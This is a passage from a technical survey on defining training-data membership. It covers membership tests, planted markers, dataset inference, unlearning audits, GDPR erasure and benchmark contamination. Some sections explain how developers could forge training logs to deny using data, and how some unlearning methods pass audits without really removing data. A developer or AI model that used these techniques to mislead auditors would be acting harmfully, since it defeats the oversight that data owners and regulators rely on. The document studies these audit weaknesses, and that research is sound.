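| Image classifier | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| News topic classifier (AG News) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Language model (AG News) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Language model (CC-News) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The two AG News rows come from the same base model and the same stories, so the difference comes from what the model learns to do. A classifier only has to learn a label, and once it has learned that from the near-duplicates, the original adds almost nothing. A language model learns to predict every token, and each exact copy makes that sequence a little more probable. The researchers could usually tell whether the data contained a ninth copy of a passage, even when eight identical copies were always present.

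A tester who knows only one or two of the near-duplicates can't reliably use this remaining trace. Liu and colleagues gave the tester part of a family of eight. The test was set to a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual rate was 70% when the tester knew one near-duplicate, 19% with two and 6% with four. A tester who raises the threshold to allow for unknown near-duplicates misses most members. The detection rate fell from 34% to zero for articles without near-duplicates, and from 99% to 17% for articles with them.

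Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-duplicates decline to judge whether the model saw the exact article, and report only that it saw the article or something close to it. The evidence for this broader conclusion can be strong, since the syndicated copies alone gave an AUC of 0.98. But all their experiments used fine-tuned or small models. After ordinary pretraining, both the true signal from the article and the false signal from its copies would probably be much weaker.

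### Counting copies

Nik Khah measures exposure by the number of exact copies of a text in the corpus, not just by whether the text is there, and asks how many copies there must be before the loss test can detect it. The test's AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 copies and 0.57 for 100 to 999 copies, but these differences are within the margin of error. For twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83.

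These comparisons use different sentences, and some are easier to predict than others. To control for this, Nik Khah ran the same 747 sentences from six novels through OLMo 2 and Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. A sentence may be common in one corpus and rare in the other. If copies matter, the model whose corpus contained more copies of a sentence should predict it better, relative to the other model.

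This design, which compared sentences only within the same novel, produced the faint correlation of −0.08 for the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for the pair with about 13 billion. The number of copies therefore explained less than 1% of the variation, and only the smaller pair's result was statistically significant. Between novels the correlation was much stronger, −0.94 for the smaller pair, but it is based on six points. It may only mean that a certain author's writing is easier for one model family for reasons unrelated to the number of copies.

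Above about 1,000 copies, the comparison between models can't separate the effect of the copies from everything else that makes a famous line easy to predict. Lines that occur this often are famous, and famous lines are common in both corpora. All twelve of Nik Khah's famous lines were more common in OLMo 2's corpus, and the ratio between the two counts varied only sixfold from line to line, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences.

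How serious this is depends on the definition. People misquote a famous line, allude to it and discuss it, and all of these can make the line easier to predict. Under an exact-match definition, their influence is a source of error. If near-duplicates count as members, the misquotations are part of the exposure the test is supposed to detect.

Nik Khah also found a sign that larger models may avoid the dilemma. The gap between famous lines and versions with one word changed grew from 0.55 nats per token in a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were equally famous in every case, so better memory is a natural explanation. But this result comes from twelve lines, and commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The figure of 1,000 copies is a rough boundary for these models and short sentences. Longer texts give a test more tokens.

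### Planting a marker

A publisher can avoid the search for controls by adding something random to its texts before it publishes them. Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a newspaper that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the newspaper ranks the real number against the other possible numbers by how probable the model finds them. If there are M possible numbers and the newspaper accepts any rank from 1 to k as evidence, then

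false-positive rate ≤ k / M

With a billion possible numbers, the chosen number would rank in the top 1,000 by chance at most once in a million times. If the model never trained on the number, the newspaper's random choice had no influence on the model. For any fixed model, at most k of the M possible numbers can be in the top k, so the chance that the newspaper chose one of them is at most k / M. This test requires no knowledge of the corpus and no retraining. The unused numbers are perfect controls because the newspaper chose the real one at random.

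The formula limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Existing tests could not detect that the model had trained on the books. Tests on the inserted sequences reached an AUC of 0.75, but only when the sequences were long and repeated often, up to 1,000 times in a book.

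Few publishers would accept a thousand repetitions of a meaningless passage, and a developer who removes duplicates may delete them. Shilov and colleagues suggest varying the passage slightly between copies, so that deduplication is more likely to miss them. The varied copies still reinforce one another in the model. The researchers acknowledge that quality filters might remove the copies, that readers would notice them, and that a determined developer could search for them.

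Some texts already contain suitable markers. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings such as cryptocurrency addresses and file hashes, which are common in code and online forums. The paper reports finding 16,989 of them in one large web corpus. For each string in a disputed dataset, an auditor generates new strings of the same type and checks whether the model assigns the real one a higher probability. One string gives little evidence, but a dataset may contain hundreds. In tests on Pythia and OLMo, whose corpora are public, the method identified training data with no false positives.

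Unlike planted markers, these strings let auditors test models that are already trained. They are of little use to novelists, though, because novels rarely contain any. A positive result also may not show which website the developer used, because a string such as the hash of a popular program can appear on hundreds of them.

Planted numbers have the same weakness if other outlets reprint them along with the article. A newspaper could use one number on its own website and another in the version it sends to syndication partners. If the model assigns a higher probability to the website's number, the text probably came from the website or from someone who copied it. This would distinguish situation (a) from situation (b), which no test on the article's ordinary wording can reliably do.

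### Testing a whole dataset

An owner of many texts can also combine weak evidence from each of them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) computes several membership scores for each text in a suspect dataset and compares them with the scores of similar texts known not to have been in the corpus. Using 1,000 texts, this procedure distinguished training data from held-out data in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both sets of texts were held out, with p-values above 0.5. However, a threshold of 0.1 is lenient, because it would allow one false accusation in every ten innocent cases.

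The researchers could use the Pile's held-out portion, which came from the same sources as the training data. Newspapers and authors rarely have a comparable set of texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating one with a language model, but generated texts can differ from the author's in ways that can make a test wrongly indicate that the author's texts were in the training data, so the method has to correct for those differences.

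Unpublished drafts are another option, since the same person wrote them on the same subject, but Zhang and colleagues point out that publication itself makes a difference. Once the flood-wall article appears, other people quote it, summarize it and argue with it. A model trained on those responses but not on the article may still predict the published version better than the draft. Under a strict definition of membership this would be a false positive, although the model did learn indirectly from the reporter's work.

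A negative result from a dataset test is also easy to misread. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on half of the suspect dataset, measures how much the model's completions for the other half change, and compares this with the change for data the model is known not to have trained on. If the difference is not statistically significant, it concludes that the model did not train on the dataset. That doesn't follow, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

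A positive result for a dataset also doesn't show that every text in it was used for training. If the developer trained on a third of the newspaper's archive, the test may be positive even though two thirds of the articles are non-members. The newspaper still couldn't tell whether the flood-wall article was in the training data.

### What does a positive result justify?

A useful measure of how strong the evidence from a positive result is is how many times more often the test flags members than non-members. In Liu and colleagues' news experiment, this ratio was about 62 when no near-duplicates were present. A positive result would then raise the probability that an article was in the training data from 50% to about 98%, or from 1% to about 39%. When near-duplicates were present, the ratio was 1, so a positive result should not change our estimate of whether the exact article was in the training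 data.

A publisher that tests 10,000 articles at a false-positive rate of 1% should expect about 100 positive results even if the developer trained on none of the articles. Cooper and colleagues' guarantee applies to each text separately, so a publisher that picks the most striking results from many tests needs a stricter threshold.

A developer might also reply that the same model could have arisen without the disputed text. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, show how to support this claim with a forged training log. Wherever one of the small batches of examples used in training contains the disputed record, the method replaces that batch in the log with one without the record that would have changed the parameters almost identically. Anyone who repeats the logged steps then arrives at nearly the same model. This worked for at least 98.8%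 of the records in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs.

Such a log shows only that the model could have been trained without the record, so a court or regulator could still ask for the original data. Kong and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, and their method fails for unusual records. A long random marker is unusual by design, so training on one would probably be harder to deny credibly than training on an ordinary news report.

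The strongest evidence the newspaper could get from the flood-wall article's wording is a long passage that the model reproduces far more readily than comparable passages it can't have trained on. If the model did this without the article in the prompt and with web search turned off, the newspaper could justifiably say that the developer trained it on the article or on a text with nearly the same wording. To say that the developer took the article from the newspaper's own website, the newspaper would also need a marker that appeared only there, or the developer's records. If the article was in the corpus only once, any of these tests would most likely be negative.

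## How does the definition change an unlearning audit?

Suppose the newspaper asks a developer to delete the flood-wall article after training has finished. The developer can easily remove the file from the stored corpus, but the parameters keep whatever effect the article had on them. Unlearning methods try to undo that effect, and an audit checks whether they succeeded. The auditor usually compares the resulting model with one retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set, the data to be unlearned.

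### The retraining standard

Let D be the corpus, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. The standard is

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

Training involves random choices, so each side stands for a range of possible models. The sign ≈ means both sides produce much the same models with much the same probabilities.

The formula takes F as given. If F leaves out most copies of the article, the retrained model on the right may still recite it, and so may an unlearned model that matches the retrained one perfectly. This happened in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, where retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

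Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a retrained model might still produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about other numbers. They therefore keep the quotation marks when they note that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard". They also describe an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures that can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because its training data include people's own photographs with the character in them.

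Retraining a large model for every request would also be very expensive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheaper method with the same guarantee. The developer splits the corpus into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. To delete a text, the developer retrains only the model for that text's shard.

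When a developer splits the training data into ten shards and trains a separate model on each, the amount of retraining this saves depends on whether the definition counts near-duplicates. If the forget set is a single article, the developer retrains one model. But if it also includes 30 near-duplicates, and all 31 texts are scattered at random over the shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.9³¹, or about 4%, so the developer will usually have to retrain nearly all the models.

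### One request under four definitions

Suppose the corpus contains the original flood-wall article, 30 syndicated copies with small edits, and another outlet's paraphrase. An auditor examines three models: the original, one retrained without the article, and one retrained without the article or its 30 copies. The table gives the verdicts we should expect. The influence verdicts assume that the article and its copies had a measurable effect together but not individually.

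| Definition | Original model | Retrained without the article | Retrained without the article and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near-duplicate family | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Paraphrase | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Influence of the article alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Influence of the article and copies together | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If only exact copies count as the same article, a developer can delete those copies, pay for a full retraining, pass an honest audit and still offer a chatbot that recites the article, because near-duplicates remain in the training data. Counting near-duplicates as well prevents this, as long as the developer can find them.

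The paraphrase definition also requires the developer to delete another outlet's report, although that outlet has not requested a deletion. Under a definition based on the article's influence alone, the developer passes the audit without doing anything, because the copies hide the article's effect. An audit based on influence therefore has to cover the whole family.

An unlearning audit also depends on how much text counts as one piece of data. In a test on language models, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats runs of seven tokens as the data to be forgotten, and trains 60 additional models to learn what losses to expect for them. But runs that short also occur in unrelated texts, so some of the article's runs would remain in the corpus even after the developer had removed every copy of the article. The paper cautions that audits based on membership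 tests may not capture all the private information a large language model can leak.

### Can the parameters prove a deletion?

Even if everyone agrees on the forget set, an auditor may be unable to tell from the finished model whether the developer really left it out. Thudi and colleagues' argument rests on forged training logs, which Kong and colleagues later used to dispute membership tests:

1. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and adjusts the parameters by new parameters = old parameters − η × average gradient, where η sets the size of the step.
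2. The batch affects the result only through this average, so a batch without the disputed record can produce almost the same parameters.
3. If the developer puts such batches in its training log, the log will pass any check that allows for small differences between computers.
4. The same parameters therefore fit two histories, one in which the developer used the record and one in which it didn't.

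So neither the parameters nor the log can prove that the record was unused. If unlearning only requires parameters that training without the record could have produced, the original model may already qualify, and the developer would not need to change it.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To forge a training step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the step. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged parameters were about 10⁻⁶ from the logged ones. The distance stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from a set of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less.

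They conclude that deletion has to be defined by the procedure the developer followed, and that outsiders must be able to check that procedure. A proof of which data entered each computation would help, but the developer could still have used the deleted record to find substitutes for it, so an auditor would also need to know where the substitutes came from.

### Are substitutes rare?

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reply that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. They consider all the data points whose gradients are within a tolerance ε of the disputed record's gradient. Under their assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

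ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing a data point hardly changes its gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. The result also extends to batches. A forger can still construct a substitute, but the data would have to be highly atypical, and an auditor could detect this with statistical tests on the logged batches.

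The result assumes that the loss changes smoothly enough with the data, that the tolerance is small, and that the data are points in a continuous space whose probability isn't concentrated on a few of them. Images fit these assumptions better than text. A text corpus consists of discrete sequences, some of which occur thousands of times, and an identical copy has the same gradient as the original. In situation (d), the corpus contains many copies of the flood-wall article, so the developer has many perfect substitutes for it, all of them ordinary news.

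Thudi and colleagues offer an analogy. Two friends lend you identical Lego blocks, and you build one of them into a castle. When its owner wants it back, you could hand over the spare and leave the castle as it is. Whether a similar swap would be cheating with the flood-wall article depends on the definition of membership. If only an exact match for a particular file counts, the developer's new log no longer contains the record. If the whole near-duplicate family counts, the auditor can search the logged batches for copies and reject the log. Dixit and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that other substitutes are hard to find once that search has ruled out the easy ones, although nobody has shown this for training a large language model.

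### Passing the test without matching the standard

Most audits compare outputs. They check whether the model still gets the forget set right, whether it still performs well on the retain set (the data it may keep), and whether membership tests still flag the forgotten data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) examined whether models that pass these checks also resemble retrained models internally.

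Researchers tested seven unlearning methods for removing one class of picture from image classifiers. As a reference, they trained ten models from scratch without that class. They compared the models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes just before its answer, using a similarity score where 1 means the same geometry. On the forgotten pictures, another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.800 to the ten. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB scored 0.517, although its outputs looked ideal, with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 98.98% on the others. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.580, so by this measure SCRUB had moved the model further from the retrained ones.

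The usual checks can even give better scores to a model that misses the standard. A membership test scored 26.3% on the retrained model and 4.2% on a model treated with a method called Amnesiac. Audits usually count a lower score as better, so the Amnesiac model beat the retrained one, which had never been trained on the data. An outsider might also be able to use unnaturally low scores to identify which data someone had asked to have deleted.

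A difference in representations doesn't prove that the deleted data are still there. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs and still differ internally. They provide better evidence of a practical risk by showing that the mismatched models relearned the forgotten class faster when fine-tuned on a few of its pictures. Removing a whole class also avoids the hardest part of the newspaper's request, because the labels already identify every picture to delete.

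For language models, an audit's result can depend on how the auditor words the questions. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle in 1986. One method they tested, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the data to be forgotten in a random direction. After RMU, direct questions recovered only one of the 25 facts. When the auditors added indirect questions, such as how long into its flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, they recovered 20.

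Including reversed questions raised the total to all 25 facts, but this last increase is less convincing. A reversed question states the fact and asks which event it belongs to, so a model could name the shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff without having retained the number. The same objection applies to NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the forget set. Its total rose from 4 facts to 7 with indirect questions and to 24 with reversed ones.

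Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a developer should also be able to show the person who made the request that something has changed. For each text, they calculate

G = average over tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)]

where p is the probability each model gives to the token. They call a method auditable if G is clearly higher for the forget set than for the retain set. They scored eleven methods on auditability, forgetting, retained performance and resistance to membership tests, and no method did well on all four.

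A high G shows that the developer changed how the model responds to the requested data, but not that the new model resembles a retrained one, because the formula doesn't include a retrained model. The developer can also produce the gap on purpose. The first stage of Tiwary and colleagues' remedy does this by training the model until G is large for the forget set. In the second stage, the original model drafts the answers, and a filter uses G to reject drafts that contain the forgotten material. The model trained on the disputed data stays in service, so this remedy deletes nothing under the retraining standard, even if the audit scores are good.

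### When the request doesn't match what the model learned

People who ask for deletion rarely know what the model learned about them or from whom. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the forget set is too narrow or too broad. They trained a model on facts about invented authors, then made it unlearn some of those facts by gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step so that the facts become less probable.

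When the request covered only some of the facts about each author, the probability of the requested answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability fell to 0.624 for omitted facts about the same authors, and almost as far, to 0.658, for facts about unrelated authors. The drop for the omitted facts was therefore due to general damage to the model, not partial forgetting. When the request also included facts that the model had never been trained on, the probability for unrelated authors fell further, to 0.412. A request that lists every fact the model might have been trained on can therefore do more harm than one limited to facts it was trained on.

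Rewording matters less, at least for knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, applied NPO and RMU to a 7-billion-parameter model to remove hazardous knowledge, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. They replaced the forget set with versions that a language model had rewritten, that carried a hidden watermark, or that had some tokens masked. The methods worked about as well as with clean data, and masking made a clear difference only when it covered more than about 30% of the tokens. They attribute this to the methods responding mainly to the key content words, which usually survive these changes.

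If this holds for news, the newspaper could submit a paraphrase of the flood-wall article and expect the model to lose the facts, but it shouldn't expect the model to lose the wording. A multiple-choice test can't detect whether a model still recites a text, and Shilov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a paraphrase affects memorization of the original wording much less than a copy does. The two studies are also consistent with each other, since unlearning carried over to the same content in other words but not to other facts about the same person.

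The retain set matters as much as the forget set, because it determines what the model should still know after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues note that if the word "Challenger" occurs only in the forget set, a model may lose the ability to answer a harmless question about Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean. When they trained on a broader set of examples that marked the boundary between what to forget and what to keep, NPO failed to remove 3 of the 25 facts, down from 24. RMU still failed on all 25.

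The boundary between what a model should forget and what it should retain is especially hard to draw in news. In Tiwary and colleagues' tests on MUSE News, a collection of news articles, their two-stage remedy raised the average forgetting score of the eleven methods from 0.575 to 0.887 but lowered average retained performance from 0.569 to 0.380. They attribute the drop to the people, phrases and themes that the forget and retain sets share, which cause the filter to also reject correct answers to legitimate questions.

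They link the overlap to the relative size of the forget and retain sets, which are equally large in MUSE. On a benchmark of invented authors with ten times as much data to retain as to forget, retained performance rose from 0.631 to 0.955. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the MUSE collection of books has the same one-to-one ratio and its score fell only from 0.420 to 0.400. A more likely reason is that different news articles report the same events. If so, a developer that deletes one newspaper's account of a flood while keeping another's is trying to remove and retain the same facts.

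### Three reasons to ask for a deletion

Bogen and colleagues separate removing training data from suppressing outputs, two goals that people often confuse under the name of unlearning. They also distinguish the data a developer can point to from latent information, the patterns a model picks up across many examples. A developer can't delete latent information from the corpus because it isn't in any particular file. A deletion request can therefore mean removing a record, removing knowledge, or suppressing an output.

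A newspaper that objects to the unauthorized use of its article wants the record removed. Retraining without the article meets this demand, even if the model can still describe the flood from other reports. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about consent to the use of personal data, where it may not matter that a model can still infer things about someone from permitted data. Forging threatens this aim more than any other, because the complaint is about what the developer did.

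An engineer whom the article accuses of ignoring the cracks wants the accusation removed from the model, whether the model learned it from the newspaper, a syndicated copy or a paraphrase. Deleting all of these may not be enough, because the model may be able to infer the accusation from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues describe a retrained model that infers a person's state of health from similar people's data and a few details in the user's prompt.

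If the newspaper's only worry is that readers will get the article free from a chatbot, suppressing the output may be enough, and a filter can do that without changing the model. But the filter has to recognize the article, so the developer may need to keep a copy of the text it was asked to delete. A filter also won't protect the newspaper once the developer has released the parameters, because users can run the model without it.

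An audit designed for one of these aims can give the wrong result for another. A recitation test would fail a developer that had removed the record but kept other copies of it, and would pass one that had only installed a good output filter.

### What does data-protection law require?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. It belongs to individuals, so the newspaper can't use it to protect its article, but the engineer might be able to use it to remove the accusation.

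The regulation defines personal data by content, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. None of the text-matching rules fits this definition. A paraphrase that names the engineer contains the engineer's personal data even if it shares no long phrase with the article. A syndicated copy may contain none if an editor has cut the accusation, but an n-gram search would still match it. An auditor would have to search for the person as well as the text, and some cases would still be difficult. For an image generator, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request should cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

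It is less clear whether the right extends from the corpus to the model. Unlearning researchers often assume that it does, but Bogen and colleagues describe the question as unsettled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed part of it in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

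This test concerns what people can get out of the model, so membership in the corpus doesn't determine the result. If the article was in the corpus once and left no recoverable trace, the engineer may have a claim against the stored corpus but not against the model. The reference to reasonably likely means also matters, because some memorized passages would take far more attempts to extract than anyone would make. The board lists membership inference and the regurgitation of training data among the attacks that developers should test for. A failed attack should count in a developer's favour only if the same attack is known to work on comparable data.

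A later ruling suggests that the answer may also depend on who holds the model. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about shareholders' comments that had been passed on without names. It held that whether such data are personal depends on whether the holder can identify the people concerned. The case did not involve AI, and it is uncertain how regulators will apply it to model parameters.

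Where the right does apply, erasure may not always require retraining. Bogen and colleagues compare output suppression to the delisting that the Court of Justice required of Google in 2019. Google had to remove links from the results shown to users in the EU, but not necessarily delete the underlying data. They expect regulators to judge a filter by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard the filter is to get around. However, a search engine links to pages that other people publish, while a developer collected the training data itself. If it collected the data unlawfully, the board's opinion allows regulators to order the erasure of the dataset or even the model, because a filter would not remedy the unlawful collection.

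## How does the definition change a claim that a benchmark was leaked?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. They usually use a model's accuracy on these questions to estimate how well it would do on others of the same kind. A benchmark is contaminated if the training corpus contains its questions or their answers. A model may do better on leaked questions than it would on others, which makes the estimate too high.

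Suppose a model answers a share a of the unleaked questions correctly and a share b of the leaked ones, and the two groups are otherwise equally hard. If a fraction c of the benchmark has leaked, then

score = (1 − c) × a + c × b

If a model answers 60% of unleaked questions and 90% of leaked ones correctly, and 20% of the benchmark leaked, it scores 66%, six points too high. The membership definition determines which questions count as leaked. A looser definition counts more of them, but it usually also brings the model's accuracy on leaked questions closer to its accuracy on the rest, because the model learned little from many of the extra matches. We therefore can't judge from a contamination rate how inflated a score is unless we know the matching rule behind it.

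### How the rule changes the rate

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the training of a coding agent, a model that edits software by itself. Its developers compared three sets of training tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. No training task had the same identifier as a test task. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because their sources name tasks differently, so even the same problem would have had a different identifier. When they compared projects instead, they found that one of the benchmark's 12, the web framework Flask, had also supplied one training task to each of two sets. Neither was the benchmark's own Flask task, so the training sets shared a project with the benchmark but no tasks.

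A leak rate also depends on whether it counts documents or test items. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns raw web pages into training data. An n-gram screen compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks and flagged 243 of them, or about four in a million, which the paper calls negligible. But those 243 documents matched 517 test items, including 322 from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU's usual test set has 14,042 questions, so if FLUX used that set, about 2.3% of the exam had leaked.

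FLUX's developers trained a model that scored 32.14% on MMLU. The pipeline removed the flagged documents before training. If they had stayed in, they could have raised the score by at most about 1.6 points, assuming the leak made the model answer every leaked question correctly. That is about ten times FLUX's 0.16-point lead over the previous best pipeline on MMLU, so a leak of four documents in a million could have affected the comparison.

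### Equivalent problems in Olmo 3's data

An n-gram screen can't find a test problem that appears in the corpus in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such semantic duplicates "soft contamination." They searched a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the post-training data they had for its assistant version. For each programming problem in two benchmarks, they took up to 100 of the texts with the most similar embeddings from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash then picked out the duplicates, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked them.

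A search found at least one duplicate for 100% of the MBPP exercises and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. These figures depend on how far the search went. Checking only the closest text for each CodeForces problem would have given a rate of 28.4%.

They then applied the filters that developers use against contamination to the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
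|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared 50-character string | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already removed benchmark text from its data, so the easiest matches were probably gone. But the filters would also miss most semantic duplicates in an unfiltered corpus, because they compare wording. Of the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter, and it gives no details.

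Spiesberger and colleagues consider their prevalence figures lower bounds, because the judge was much more likely to miss a partial match than to accept a non-duplicate. This reasoning is sound for the number of duplicate pairs but less so for the share of test problems with at least one duplicate, since a single false match is enough to count a problem. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The recheck should remove many of these false matches, but the researchers don't report its error rate. The MBPP figure is safer. About 40% of the most similar texts were duplicates, so whether an exercise is counted rarely depends on a single match.

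The figures also depend on the functional definition, which counts texts that teach the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the duplicate pairs by type. In 63.2% of the pairs for CodeForces and 42.9% of those for MBPP, the problem statements differed but the algorithm was the same. Only 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 21.5% of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language.

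One MBPP exercise, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text is a standard programming-course exercise that has the same solution, which is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Another MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a short C function with a rounding error that makes it return the wrong volume. A model that copied the function exactly would fail the test.

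### What training on duplicates does to a score

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and MuSR's murder mysteries, which a program generates from a tree of clues. Each semantic duplicate of a mystery told a new story with the same solution. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

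| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries it had never trained on, as much as on those it had. It must have learned how to solve this type of mystery, since remembering individual solutions would have helped only with the seen half. Part of the gain came from Claude Opus 4.5's worked solutions in the fine-tuning data. In a shorter run on exact copies, accuracy was 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini and 87.1% with Opus's.

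The pattern was different for the other benchmarks. Exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mainly with those exercises, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar to the test items produced no substantial gains on any of the three benchmarks, so exposure to the same topic doesn't explain the improvement.

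Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. However, their related benchmarks are too weak to show convincingly that the gains are shallow. For MuSR they used a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing would score about 24%. A model that close to guessing might not score higher even if its reasoning had improved somewhat. For ZebraLogic they used school science questions, which test something else. HumanEval, the related benchmark for MBPP, is a closer match. Training on the semantic duplicates raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like an improvement in programming than in taking one test.

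They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For a given MBPP exercise, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which implies about four duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models fine-tuned without duplicates.

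That gain supports the claim that small doses matter, but the dose is natural only in a limited sense, because the rate comes from common elementary exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR mysteries. With 125 mysteries duplicated at once, mysteries also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and about half of the gap that appeared later came from a decline in the model trained without duplicates.

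The search also found ordinary leaks. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% during preference tuning, whose data contained no copies, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase to the copies, but reinforcement learning could have improved the model's reasoning without them. The leak can therefore explain at most 4.5 points of the final score, unless copies also appeared in the unsearched pretraining data. Because of the leak, many puzzles in the "unseen" half of Spiesberger and colleagues' own experiment were not new to the model.

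### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Researchers can't search the corpora of most commercial models in this way, so claims about contamination in those models usually depend on what the models can recall. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the human fix. It passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests.

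OpenAI looked for contamination in three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The procedure was automated:

1. GPT-5 received a task's identifier, description, human fix and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its prompts after each attempt.
3. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained.
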